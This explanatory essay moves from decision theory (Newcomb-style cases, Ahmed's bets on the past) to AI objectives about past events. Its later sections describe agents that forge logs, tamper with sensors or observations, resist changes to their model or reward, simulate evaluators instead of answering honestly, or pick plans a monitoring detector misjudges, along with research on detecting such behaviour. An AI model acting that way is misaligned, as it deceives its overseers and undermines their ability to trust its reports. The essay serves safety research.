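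Evidentialists and causalists agree that a student who hopes to pass should study. Evidentialists point out that, in a deterministic world, whether the student will pass is already settled, just as last year's inspections are. They conclude that an event can be settled and still be relevant to a decision. Causalists reply that studying still causes the student to pass.

On the functional reading, an agent controls the output of its decision procedure and, through that output, whatever follows from each run. Friday's copy can affect what happened after Monday's run, because that run computed the same answer, but not anything that happened before the procedure first ran. Influence still travels forwards in time, but it starts from every run of the procedure, including past ones.

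The two readings recommend different actions when the agent already knows the past event. In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert without cash. The driver is selfish but excellent at predicting people, and offers a lift only to those predicted to pay $10,000 on reaching the city. Once in the city, an EDT passenger keeps the money, because the rescue is already known and paying would provide no further evidence about it. An FDT passenger pays, because the driver's prediction depended on the same decision procedure the passenger is now using. FDT passengers get lifts and EDT passengers mostly don't, but an FDT passenger must pay $10,000 while already safe and certain of the payoffs.

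### Betting on the Past

The copied program shows that ignoring a dependable connection can be costly, but committed two-boxers may accept the loss. Arif Ahmed, the defender of EDT, looked for a case in which they would not. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P, which is that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Her profits and losses are as follows:

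| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. Ahmed makes P a claim about Christmas Day, 10 million BC, to prevent quibbles about last-minute causes. P is true if the state of the world on that day, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. She believes that determinism is true and that she is still free to choose.

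Suzie can't influence anything that happened in 10 million BC, so under CDT she gives P the same probability p whichever bet she takes. Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, so it dominates Bet 2.

But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past didn't determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before choosing. A bookmaker could offer her the same pair of bets every day and collect a dollar each time she took Bet 1.

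David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals helps explain how CDT goes wrong here. Suppose Suzie lowers her hand. To work out what would have happened if she had raised it, Lewis considers a world with the same history until just before the choice. Determinism rules out a different act after the same history, so that world must contain a small violation of the actual laws, which he called a miracle. Bet 1 pays its $10 prize only in such worlds. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to staking $1, at odds of ten to one, on the laws of nature failing in the next few minutes.

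He reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them insisted that CDT doesn't really recommend Bet 1. This makes the case more awkward for them than Newcomb's problem, where many readily defend taking both boxes. The case also requires only a belief in determinism and free choice, which many philosophers hold, rather than a superhuman predictor.

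Rejecting determinism doesn't remove the difficulty. Ahmed describes a second pair of bets, on a past state Q that is merely correlated with the choice. The first bet pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. If Q has a probability of 20% when Suzie takes the first bet and 80% when she takes the second, she loses 20 cents on average with the first and gains 20 cents with the second. CDT still recommends the first, because it pays $2 more whether or not Q is true.

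One reply is that Suzie's act does cause the past state. Some philosophers define a cause as something a free agent could use to manipulate its effect, and her hand movement meets that definition. CDT then recommends Bet 2, but this view also implies that every determined human action affects the distant past. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this result is still about causation.

Evidentialists can give a simpler account. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed suggests that people should think of a decision as a choice between roads that were always separate, rather than as a fork in one road. On this view, Suzie chooses between a world where P was always true and one where it was always false. The pasts of such worlds usually differ only in microscopic ways that nobody cares about, but Billy's bet gives her a reason to care.

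FDT arguably also recommends Bet 2, but for a different reason. Suzie's decision procedure had not run by 10 million BC, so she doesn't control the state of the world then. But her deliberation is part of the calculation of what that state leads to. An FDT agent can therefore hold the ancient state fixed and treat its consequences as depending on the procedure's output. This verdict is less secure than EDT's because FDT has no agreed method for working out what would follow if a mathematical function gave a different output.

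### Why the past and the laws can't both stay fixed

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that the difficulty affects a very wide class of formulas, so causalists may not be able to rescue CDT by finding a better one. Every formula in the class values an act by supposing that the agent performs it, adjusting the probabilities accordingly and taking the expected value. EDT and the main versions of CDT belong to this class and differ only in how they adjust the probabilities.

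Let D be the proposition that a particular set of deterministic laws is true, and suppose the agent thinks D more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with those laws, implies that the agent now raises a hand. The agent believes it can influence neither D nor H, so under CDT each should have the same probability whatever the agent does, but this is impossible.

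Suppose the agent raises its hand. If D is true, H must be true, so D can't be more probable than H. Now suppose the agent keeps its hand down. If D is true, H must be false, so D can't be more probable than not-H. If the act makes no difference to either probability, D is no more probable than H and no more probable than not-H. One of those two has a probability of one-half or less, so D does too, which contradicts the assumption that D is more likely than not.

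Elga's main proof uses two decisions that the agent faces with the same beliefs, and it doesn't require the probabilities of D and H to stay fixed. In the first decision, the agent wants only to speak the truth, and it asserts D by raising its hand or denies D by keeping it down. If it thinks D is likely, it should raise its hand. The second decision is a Newcomb problem in which the agent gains M if H is true and a smaller amount, T, if it keeps its hand down. By causal dominance, it should keep its hand down.

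The following table gives the probability of each combination once the agent supposes that it performs the act. D rules out the two combinations with probability zero.

| | D and H | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing it raises its hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing it keeps its hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

In the first decision, raising the hand is worth a and keeping it down is worth d + f, so the theory must make a greater than d + f. In the second, raising the hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. For the second to be greater however small T is compared with M, a + b must be no greater than d. Combining the two requirements gives

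d + f < a ≤ d − b

and so f + b < 0. No two probabilities can have a negative sum, so no theory of this type gives both recommendations in every case.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids the problem because it recommends that the agent raise its hand in the second decision when M is large enough. A causal decision theorist has to give up at least one of three things, which are betting on well-supported laws, taking both boxes in Newcomb-style problems where the past stands in for a box, and valuing acts by supposition. Elga finds all three appealing and doesn't say which to give up.

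McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* shows that Lewis's miracles cause trouble even in the first decision. Suppose D is true and the agent wins $1 by betting on it. On Lewis's account, if the agent had bet against D, a miracle would have made D false and the agent would still have won. The bet against D therefore looks at least as good as the bet on it, even though the agent is almost certain that D is true.

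### Replies that let Suzie win

Any causalist who wants Suzie to take Bet 2 must avoid the dominance argument. Let p₁ and p₂ be the weights a theory gives to P on the supposition that she takes Bet 1 and Bet 2, respectively. A theory that ranks bets by expected value can recommend Bet 2 only if 11p₂ − 10 is greater than 11p₁ − 1, which means that p₂ must exceed p₁ by more than 9/11, or about 0.82. The replies in this group justify this difference in several ways.

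Cian Dorr proposes that when people ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, they should hold the laws fixed and let microscopic details of the past vary. McNamara retells Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and his career would have rested on a mistake. Dorr's account avoids this absurd-sounding result. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* says that a version of CDT built on Dorr's counterfactuals would give Ahmed's preferred answers. Ahmed objects that the dependence this version relies on is not causal. A causalist who accepts that dependence has conceded that a rational choice can depend on a connection to the past that isn't cause and effect.

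Lewis's rules may not require holding the past fixed as strictly as they appear to. Rennick and McDonnell (2025) point out in *Backwards counterfactuals* that "hold the past fixed" is a rule of thumb. Lewis wrote that one should avoid large violations of the laws of nature and then keep as much of space and time as possible exactly as it was, with no special treatment for the past. Their example is a woman who bangs her knee while entering a time machine in 2020 and steps out in 1970 with a bruise. If 1970 had to stay fixed, she would have had the bruise even if she hadn't banged her knee. But the bang causes the bruise, so the example doesn't justify Suzie in treating an ancient state as depending on her when she has no causal route to it.

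Others exclude some possibilities from the calculation instead of treating the past as dependent on the choice. Elga describes a proposal by Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson to exclude combinations of act and background that the laws of nature rule out. For Suzie, this leaves only the $1 loss from Bet 1 and the $1 gain from Bet 2. Boris Kment similarly proposes evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with every truth beyond the agent's influence. The drawback is that dominance is no longer a general rule. A causalist can still use it in an ordinary Newcomb problem but must abandon it when the settled facts would determine the act.

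McNamara's solution is to make what stays fixed depend on context. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads while a genuinely random coin is in the air, and the coin then lands heads. Most people would agree that this person would have won by accepting, so they hold the result fixed even though it came after the decision. McNamara argues that the question under discussion often determines what people hold fixed, and that a version of CDT that takes this into account gives the intuitive answer in both of Ahmed's cases. It still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

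This reply preserves more of what causalists want than the others do, but it needs a principled rule for identifying the relevant question. Elga considered a theory of this kind and saw the same difficulty, especially when a single choice is a bet on both the laws and the past. Without such a rule, two people who describe the same decision differently could get different advice.

### Replies that keep the dominance argument

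Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's proof but denies that it shows CDT to be at fault. She treats the laws of nature as a very reliable predictor. H then amounts to a forecast, made according to D, that the agent will raise its hand. As the agent becomes more confident of what it will do, it should become more confident that the forecast matches its action. Its probabilities therefore change while it deliberates, and they can change differently in Elga's two decisions.

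In her example, a person who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the person would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the person would go. Someone who starts out 75% sure of staying values staying at 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going at 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. Leaning towards staying raises the probability of staying, which makes staying look better still, so on a standard account of deliberation this person stays.

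In a second case, a Newcomb problem replaces the offer. A second predictor has paid $20 into the person's bank account if she forecast that they would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going to Secaucus is $5 better whatever she forecast, so the same person, with the same initial beliefs, takes the bus. The two decisions lead the person to different probabilities by the time they act. Elga proved that no single set of probabilities supports both choices, but Fusco replies that the person only has to start from the same set.

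If the agent faces both of Elga's decisions at once, the total payoff is the sum of the prizes. Suppose keeping the hand down earns a sure $1,000 and a correct bet on D earns $2,000. Keeping the hand down no longer dominates, because the agent could gain more by raising it and being right about D. If a correct bet on D earns only $100, keeping the hand down dominates again, and the agent should do so.

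Fusco answers the charge that CDT can't consistently bet on the laws and take both boxes, but the reply doesn't help Suzie. Bet 1 is $9 better at every probability of P, so deliberation won't reverse CDT's recommendation. A causalist who adopts Fusco's approach and leaves the payoffs as they are must still accept a sure loss. Another drawback is that the size of a prize can change what an agent believes about its own acts, and so about the past.

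Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* traces the difficulty to the standard theory of counterfactuals, on which deterministic laws would have been different if anybody had done otherwise. It offers two remedies. One allows impossible worlds, where the agent acts differently even though the history and the laws are the same as in the actual world. The other changes how descriptions of the decision problem refer to the laws. Either remedy lets a causalist bet on a law without worrying that placing the bet would require a violation of that law. As Elga notes, both give up fairly basic assumptions about how counterfactual reasoning works. Both are also meant for bets on the laws. For bets on the past, Williamson and Sandgren separately propose excluding impossible combinations.

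James Joyce questions whether the dominance argument applies. If D is true, only one of the agent's apparent options is physically possible, although the agent doesn't know which. Joyce therefore denies that Ahmed's bet on the past is a genuine Newcomb problem. According to Fusco, Joyce replies that a decision theorist can ignore the cases where D is true and advise the agent only about the rest. McNamara reports that Joyce thinks being certain of determinism prevents people from seeing themselves as free only in certain problems of this kind, not in general.

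This protects causal dominance in the cases where causalists most want to use it. But Suzie is certain of determinism, so if CDT ignores the deterministic cases, it gives her no guidance, even though nearly everybody finds her choice easy. Ahmed replies that decision theory exists to guide the decisions people actually face, whatever physicists eventually discover about them.

Given these replies, the causalist position on ordinary decisions is reasonable. Suzie's problem arises because her payoff depends on the facts that determine her act, and such dependence is rare. The case is still a serious objection to the claim that a rational agent must always hold the past fixed, since a causalist who wants her to win has to qualify that claim. It doesn't support paying for a fire drill, because the drill is only loosely correlated with last year's inspections.

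### An agent that wants something to have happened

An agent that accepts acausal influence does not assume it can influence every past event. Suppose that last January the factory's program received a message asking it to inspect an old boiler. This January a fresh run of the program, with no memory of the first, receives the identical undated message. Its objective assigns $5,000 to last year's inspection if it took place. Another inspection would cost $200 and achieve nothing, because the owner is about to scrap the boiler.

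Both runs use the same program and input, so if the agent complies, the earlier run complied too, and the result is worth $5,000 − $200 = $4,800. If it ignores the message, so did the earlier run, and the result is worth nothing. An agent that follows EDT or FDT therefore inspects a boiler that nobody will use again. A CDT agent ignores the message, because whether the first inspection happened is already settled.

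Even a partial match can be enough to justify complying. Suppose an engineer has since updated the program, and there is only a 10% chance that the old version made this decision by the same procedure; otherwise, the two choices are unrelated. Complying then raises the probability of last year's inspection by 10 percentage points, which is worth $500, more than the $200 cost.

Suppose instead that the objective is worth $5,000 if a technician chose a careful configuration last December, and that carefully configured agents usually comply with such messages. As with the fire drill, an EDT agent complies unless it can read its configuration, and an FDT agent refuses and keeps its $200. But if the technician first tested the program and chose the configuration based on its behavior, the FDT agent also complies, because the choice then depended on an earlier run of the same program.

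| Past event that the objective concerns | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier run of the program complied with the same message | Ignores | Complies | Complies |
| A technician chose a careful configuration without testing the program | Ignores | Complies, if it can't read the configuration | Ignores |
| It rained on a particular day last year | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

Suppose the agent decides by an arbitrary rule, such as complying only if the thousandth digit of pi is even. An earlier run with the same program and input would have used the same rule and reached the same answer, so the two choices would still match. The technician's configuration would no longer be correlated with the choice, because it has no effect on the digits of pi. The rain has no connection with the agent's choice under any rule. If an objective concerns an event like the rain, even an agent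 that accepts acausal influence can only look for evidence of what happened.

Reliable information about the event can also remove the incentive. If the agent reads a trustworthy report that last year's inspection never took place, then under EDT complying can't be evidence that it did. An FDT agent also stops complying if the earlier run saw no such report, because that run was responding to a different input. But suppose last year's owner simulated how the agent would respond to exactly this report, and paid for the inspection only if the simulated agent complied. The FDT agent then complies even after reading that the inspection never happened, for the same reason that it pays the driver in the city.

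Acausal reasoning can discourage record tampering as well as encourage it. Suppose the agent values each of last year's inspections at $100 and finds forty entries in the log. It believes that earlier runs of the program had the same opportunity to add false entries and would have made the same choice. Adding an entry now would therefore lead it to expect that five of the forty are false, lowering its estimate of the inspections' total value by $500. The agent leaves the log alone, whereas similar reasoning led John to corrupt a record in the Torture case.

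## Whether an objective can refer to the event instead of its record

To make an objective refer to a past event, designers need a rule that infers what happened from the data that exist now. If e stands for a possible past and D for the data, the agent then maximises

Σ_e P(e | D) × u(e)

where u(e) is the value of that past and P(e | D) is the probability that the rule gives it.

An agent can expect to gain by changing D only if the rule fails to allow for the change. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an inspection in a given week. The staff log 90% of inspections and make a false entry in 10% of the weeks without one. A rule based on these figures puts the probability of an inspection at 0.9 if there is an entry and 0.1 if there is none. If each inspection is worth $100, the week is worth $50 on average before anyone reads the log. An agent that always adds an entry raises this to $90.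 A rule that allowed for this would give the entry no weight and leave the value at $50, so the $40 gain comes entirely from the first rule's error.

An objective can therefore refer to the event, but it needs a rule that infers the past from data the agent may influence, and it is only as reliable as that inference. Designers have tried basing the rule on four main sources: the agent's full history, its model of the world, a reading of a trained network's beliefs, and a mathematical description of a moment in the past. Each removes the incentive to forge the record under some assumptions, but gives the agent something else to manipulate if those assumptions fail.

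### Scoring the whole history

A reward function whose only input is today's log can't distinguish a forged entry from a genuine one. If its input also includes every action the agent has taken, it can distinguish the entries the agent typed. Everitt and colleagues call such reward functions history-based. They show that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is always a history-based reward function under which the agent avoids tampering with the function's inputs.

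A deterministic policy that performs the task prescribes exactly one action after each history, so the full history shows whether the agent has followed it at every step. If the reward is 1 as long as the agent has done so and 0 from its first deviation onwards, the agent does best to follow the policy. Tampering is a deviation, so it reduces the reward to 0 from then on.

In one example, an agent on a grid can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera's view. The agent gets the history-based reward only if it takes one step up, then steps to the right and stops, which pushes the real diamond into the goal area. Fake diamonds don't increase this reward, because it doesn't count diamonds.

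The drawback, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that the designer must already know a good policy, and it would usually be easier to program the agent to follow that policy. A useful reward function would reward a completed task however the agent achieved it, but it would then have to infer completion from observations that the agent can influence. In a random or unfamiliar environment, there may also be no reliable policy unless the observations carry some information about the task.

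An objective about last year's inspections doesn't meet the condition, because a policy that starts in January can't carry them out. The owner could still use the history in a more limited way, by rewarding entries that were in the log before the agent's first action and giving no reward for entries the agent typed later. This stops the crudest forgery. But if the agent persuades a clerk to add the entries, the history contains only a message to the clerk, and applying the rule requires working out what the message led to.

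The rule also needs an accurate copy of the history, and Orseau and Ring's work on memory shows how an environment could falsify the stored copy. A history-based reward function cannot prevent its own replacement either, because it can no longer penalise the agent once the agent has installed a new one.

### Scoring the inferred state of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes defining utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He cares about their happiness and judges it from this mental model. Watching a film shows him things that aren't happening, but it doesn't change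 what he believes about the dogs.

In the formal version, the agent selects the program q₀ that best explains its history h:

q₀ = argmax_q P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs. The chosen program has internal states, which can include quantities that the agent never observes. The utility of the history is then

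u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) × u₀(h, z)

where z is a sequence of internal states and u₀ is the utility defined over the model. Because z covers earlier times too, u₀ can depend on last year's inspections as easily as on the present state of the boilers.

Hibbard tests the idea in a small world with three on-off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is on if exactly one of r and v was on before, except that 1% of the time s takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v but not r, and it earns 1 each time it guesses r correctly. It can also overwrite what it sees, as with the delusion box.

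Hibbard proves that once the agent has learned this model, it won't overwrite its observations. The hidden r always equals the s that the agent saw one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching always guesses r correctly. If it overwrites its observations, its accuracy soon falls to 99%, then to about 98%, and eventually drifts towards 50%. The false observations don't raise its utility, because its utility depends on r.

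Hibbard demonstrates this by example and does not claim a proof for agents in general. He also notes an exception in a deterministic world, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without observing it and so no longer has a reason to keep its observations accurate. Something similar applies to records of the past. Once the factory's agent has learned all it can from last year's log, it has no reason to preserve the log for the owner, though it has no reason to forge entries either.

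*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches a compatible result in a different formal setting. An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world apart from the delusion, but an agent still learning its utility function may have an incentive to manipulate what it learns.

### Finding the inspection in the model

The agent learns its model after the designer has written the utility function, so the designer can't refer to a specific variable in advance. Hibbard proposes writing a description and having an algorithm look for the part of the model that matches it. In the small world, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", and only r matches. A realistic description might specify John Smith's health and include his name, address and photographs to help the algorithm find him. If nothing matches,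 the agent fails or keeps learning until something does. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms will exist.

In the factory example, the description has to match the inspections, not the log entries. If the algorithm picks the entries, the agent will forge them even though it knows that no inspection took place.

Everitt and colleagues study a more general version, which they call belief-based rewards. A predictive agent often compresses its history into a belief state, which could be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function takes this belief state as input instead of the camera image, so it has to match the model's encoding, and two models may encode the same belief differently. For example, 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 might appear as (0.9, 0.1) in one model and (0.1, 0.9) in another. If further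 training changed the encoding from the first to the second, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

An agent that foresees this may resist changes to its predictive model, just as it may resist changes to its reward function. The same remedy, planning as though the current model would guide all later actions, works if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. It doesn't help if the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, because the agent can then seek out situations that produce those beliefs.

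The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent's view clears if it tries to add a fifth fake, so later observations can reveal where the real diamonds are. Training a model to predict observations therefore rewards it for tracking their locations. If no later observation could depend on a fact, this training does not reward the model for representing it.

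Predicting future observations sometimes requires estimating whether a past event happened. If a missed inspection makes a boiler more likely to fail in March, a good predictor will estimate whether the inspection took place. But if the inspection left no trace except its log entry, the model can predict everything it will ever observe without estimating whether the inspection happened, so there may be no belief on which to base the reward.

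### Asking a trained model what happened

Designers can't directly read a large neural network's belief state, because nobody has labelled its parts. They could instead train the network to report what it believes. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, gave this problem its usual name, eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One model predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks a sequence whose predicted images look good to people.

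The chosen actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting image, the model must in some sense internally represent the swap or tampering. The plan is therefore to train a second output, called the reporter, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter do perfectly on such cases. A direct translator converts the model's beliefs into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ when tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the owner needs the truth. If the human answers used for training contain mistakes, the simulator fits them better than the translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

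Suppose the factory owner trains a reporter on the weeks when he personally watched the inspections. A direct translator would also report what happened in the other weeks. A human simulator would instead report what he would conclude from the log and the door-badge data, so an objective based on it would still depend on the records, and the agent could change its answer by forging both.

More sensors make forgery harder, but Christiano and colleagues think it needlessly dangerous to rely on adding sensors to guard the diamond from the AI that is supposed to protect it. In 2021 they were optimistic about making significant progress on the problem within a year. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to suggest solutions, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case, because ARC could find a failure for every training strategy it had thought of.

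### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved theorems that formalize part of this argument. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, and an agent robustly capable if it performs optimally however conditions change. One theorem is that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly.

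Their main theorem assumes that feedback is perfect during training, that the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation training doesn't cover, and that the training method doesn't favour some robustly capable agents over others. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. No amount of correct feedback on behaviour rules this out, because the honest agent and the simulator behave identically wherever the feedback applies.

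The theorem doesn't show that honest agents are impossible or even unlikely. Training might happen to favour them, perhaps because direct translation is simpler. The theorem also leaves open methods that use a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a research direction. They prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding true answers at least targets the right behaviour.

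They assume throughout that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues treat a possible mismatch as a central difficulty. In their example, a predictor tracks what is at each point in space, while its owner thinks in terms of "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". Translating between these is easy, but a powerful model might use concepts that don't correspond so neatly to "inspection".

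*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a way to encourage honest answers despite these limits. Developers train a language model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and tell the model which level applies. When they use the model, they ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. They hope the model will extrapolate from the trend, but they can't use feedback to check whether it does so correctly beyond the best available evaluator.

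### Experiments on detecting false measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* turned the vault into a set of programming puzzles. Each is a short Python program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside, and a protector and a robber each take some actions. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness and two rewritten functions keep all three measurements positive.

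The detector learns from trusted examples, where the measurements always match the truth, and untrusted ones, where they may not, without labels showing which untrusted ones are false. The researchers measured how often it ranked a genuine case above a false one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. They built three other datasets on the same principle, containing stories about an AI that may deceive its auditor, texts with modifications that can mimic one another, and computer functions that may pass their tests despite being wrong.

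One technique exploits disagreement between measurements. If two are positive and one is negative, someone may have faked the first two and missed the third. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise signs of such cases inside the model, and then applied it where all the measurements agreed. This technique did best on the stories but was still far from perfect. On the computer functions, no technique did much to close the large gap between simple methods and a model trained on the true answers. On the vault puzzles, four techniques beat the simple methods, but the paper's text and its summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to the model trained on the true answers. The researchers created the false measurements themselves, so these results don't show whether a model would tamper with measurements.

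ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a related approach, which looks inside the predictor for a difference between a diamond that really stays and one that only appears to. A detector can flag cases where the model's internal activity is unusual compared with trusted cases, even if nobody understands that activity. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when the name came from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names and had to flag the Bob-like cases among hard questions.

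The best detector ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time on average for Mistral and 79% for Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 80% and often near chance. No detector worked for every model and task.

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection did not improve, and often got much worse, on all but one dataset. The detectors had probably been recognising the name. In the factory, a detector trained on weeks when the owner was present might similarly learn to recognise the owner's presence rather than the inspection.

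Other methods can recover much of the information that models don't disclose. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. The most effective techniques supplied the beginning of a response for the model to complete, and the completion often revealed the fact. *MechELK* (2026) reports that a method based on internal activity identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

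*Rift* (2026) notes that methods for finding truth inside a model without labelled examples often find some other prominent feature instead. The paper looks for signs of internal conflict when a model deceives. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2025), no single kind of detection is yet robust against deception that adapts to it.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) comes closest to asking a model about its own altered record. The researchers changed a model's answer while it was still writing. In all 19 models they tested, the text after the change became more surprising by the model's own probabilities, but almost none of the models reported any tampering. Models that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing. An unexpected word can be surprising no matter who wrote it, so the internal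 signal doesn't establish that the models knew about the interference. The results do show that a model's account of its recent past can be wrong even when its internal activity reflects a change.

These methods are more useful for monitoring an agent than for defining its objective. A detector that ranks 94% of pairs correctly may be accurate enough to spot false entries made by careless staff. But if an agent's reward depends on the detector, and the agent searches thousands of plans for the highest score, it will tend to find plans that the detector misjudges.

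### Pointing at a person in the past

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a proposal by the researcher Tamsin Leake, makes the most direct attempt to put a past event into an objective. It extends the idea of asking what would have happened under different conditions, and applies it to a person who gave an answer before the AI started. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A program generates a large random file, perhaps a gigabyte, and sends it to a person's computer. This file is called the question, although it asks nothing.
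2. The person spends a day thinking and sends back a file of their own, called the answer.
3. Only then does the AI start. Its goal is to maximise the utility function that the person would have sent back if the first file had contained a real question, such as what the utility function should be.
4. The hypothetical person doesn't have to finish in a day. The answer can be a formula that refers to another hypothetical day, which starts with the notes from the previous one. A long series of such days could work on the problem.

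The random file works as an address because a gigabyte contains eight billion bits, so the same sequence will practically never occur anywhere else by chance. The two files only need to identify the person. The AI can then study that person by any method to learn their values, rather than having to learn them from the files.

An AI can't persuade a person who answered before it existed to name an easier goal. Supporters therefore say that the AI "can't Goodhart the past", referring to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or machines aim for it. But the AI's goal is a mathematical expression that has to pick out the person from a description of the whole world, and the AI may be able to affect what the expression picks out.

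Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, have written out such an expression. It covers every universe that a computer could generate and, within each one, pairs of programs, f and g. Program f separates a complete state of the world into the random file and everything else. Program g puts the two parts back together and can substitute a different file. A pair counts only if f finds the real file and can also recover any replacement that g inserts. Pairs get more weight if they are simple and run quickly, and if the altered world shares much of its past with the real one.

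The expression then searches the altered world's future for an answer, which must begin with a signature computed from both the answer and the hypothetical question. Each remaining combination of universe, location and answer gives a way to score the AI's possible actions, and the AI's goal combines these scores.

### Copies of the past

Even without interference, the expression may pick out the wrong thing. The file may exist in memory, on disk and in a backup nobody opened. Replacing the backup wouldn't change what the person read, so the answer would still be a response to random noise. The signature should exclude this case, because a person who never saw the replacement question couldn't sign an answer to it. But one of the locating programs, or the AI, might compute a valid signature itself. Leake and Persson make the signature require a lot of computation to discourage this, and they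 hope to find a formal way to rule it out.

Deliberate interference is harder to prevent, because anyone who has seen the random file can copy it, even though nobody could have guessed it. The AI could fill its surroundings with copies, each in a staged scene where someone appears to ask for a goal that is easy to achieve. If the staged scenes are simpler to describe than the original laptop, the expression might give them more weight. The AI would still know which scene was the original, but its goal, as written, would refer to the copies too.

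To prevent this, Leake and Persson have the expression choose the matching world-states that are closest in time. They also add two files, one made before the question and one made after it but before the AI starts, and require the later file to lie in the question's future. A copy made after the AI starts should then fail. This defence depends on the expression correctly inferring the order of events, and someone who simulates the whole scene can reproduce all the files in the right order.

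Critics imagine that a distant civilisation could simulate the question, the person and the AI's launch, and then insert its own answer. Its simulation would only have to be a plausible candidate for the world that the expression describes, so it wouldn't need to reach the real AI. Supporters concede that their defences may not be sufficient. Whether this would work depends on the prior probability of such simulations, which nobody knows how to estimate.

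How much harm hostile candidates can do depends on how the expression combines all the candidates. Suppose 5% of the weight goes to hostile simulations. If the AI averages all the utility functions, the hostile ones influence every decision. One critic suggests picking a single candidate at random instead, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding the hostile ones and a 5% chance of obeying one of them completely. Leake and Persson consider replacing the average with a bargaining procedure that makes it harder for some utility functions to threaten others.

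### What the person would have said

The hypothetical question is also ambiguous, because the file could have been different in more than one way. A program could model a change to only the bits on the disk, so that the sender's copy no longer matches. It could instead model the random number generator producing the new text, which is possible but extremely unlikely. The person might react differently in each case, and a long series of hypothetical days would magnify the difference.

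Leake replies that the expression always has a definite value, so the hypothetical may be wrong but is not undefined. This answers only part of the objection, because a definite value is of little use if it comes from the wrong hypothetical world. One suggestion is that the AI should remain uncertain about the right way to construct hypotheticals and try to use the one people would endorse, but that requires another rule for inferring what people would endorse.

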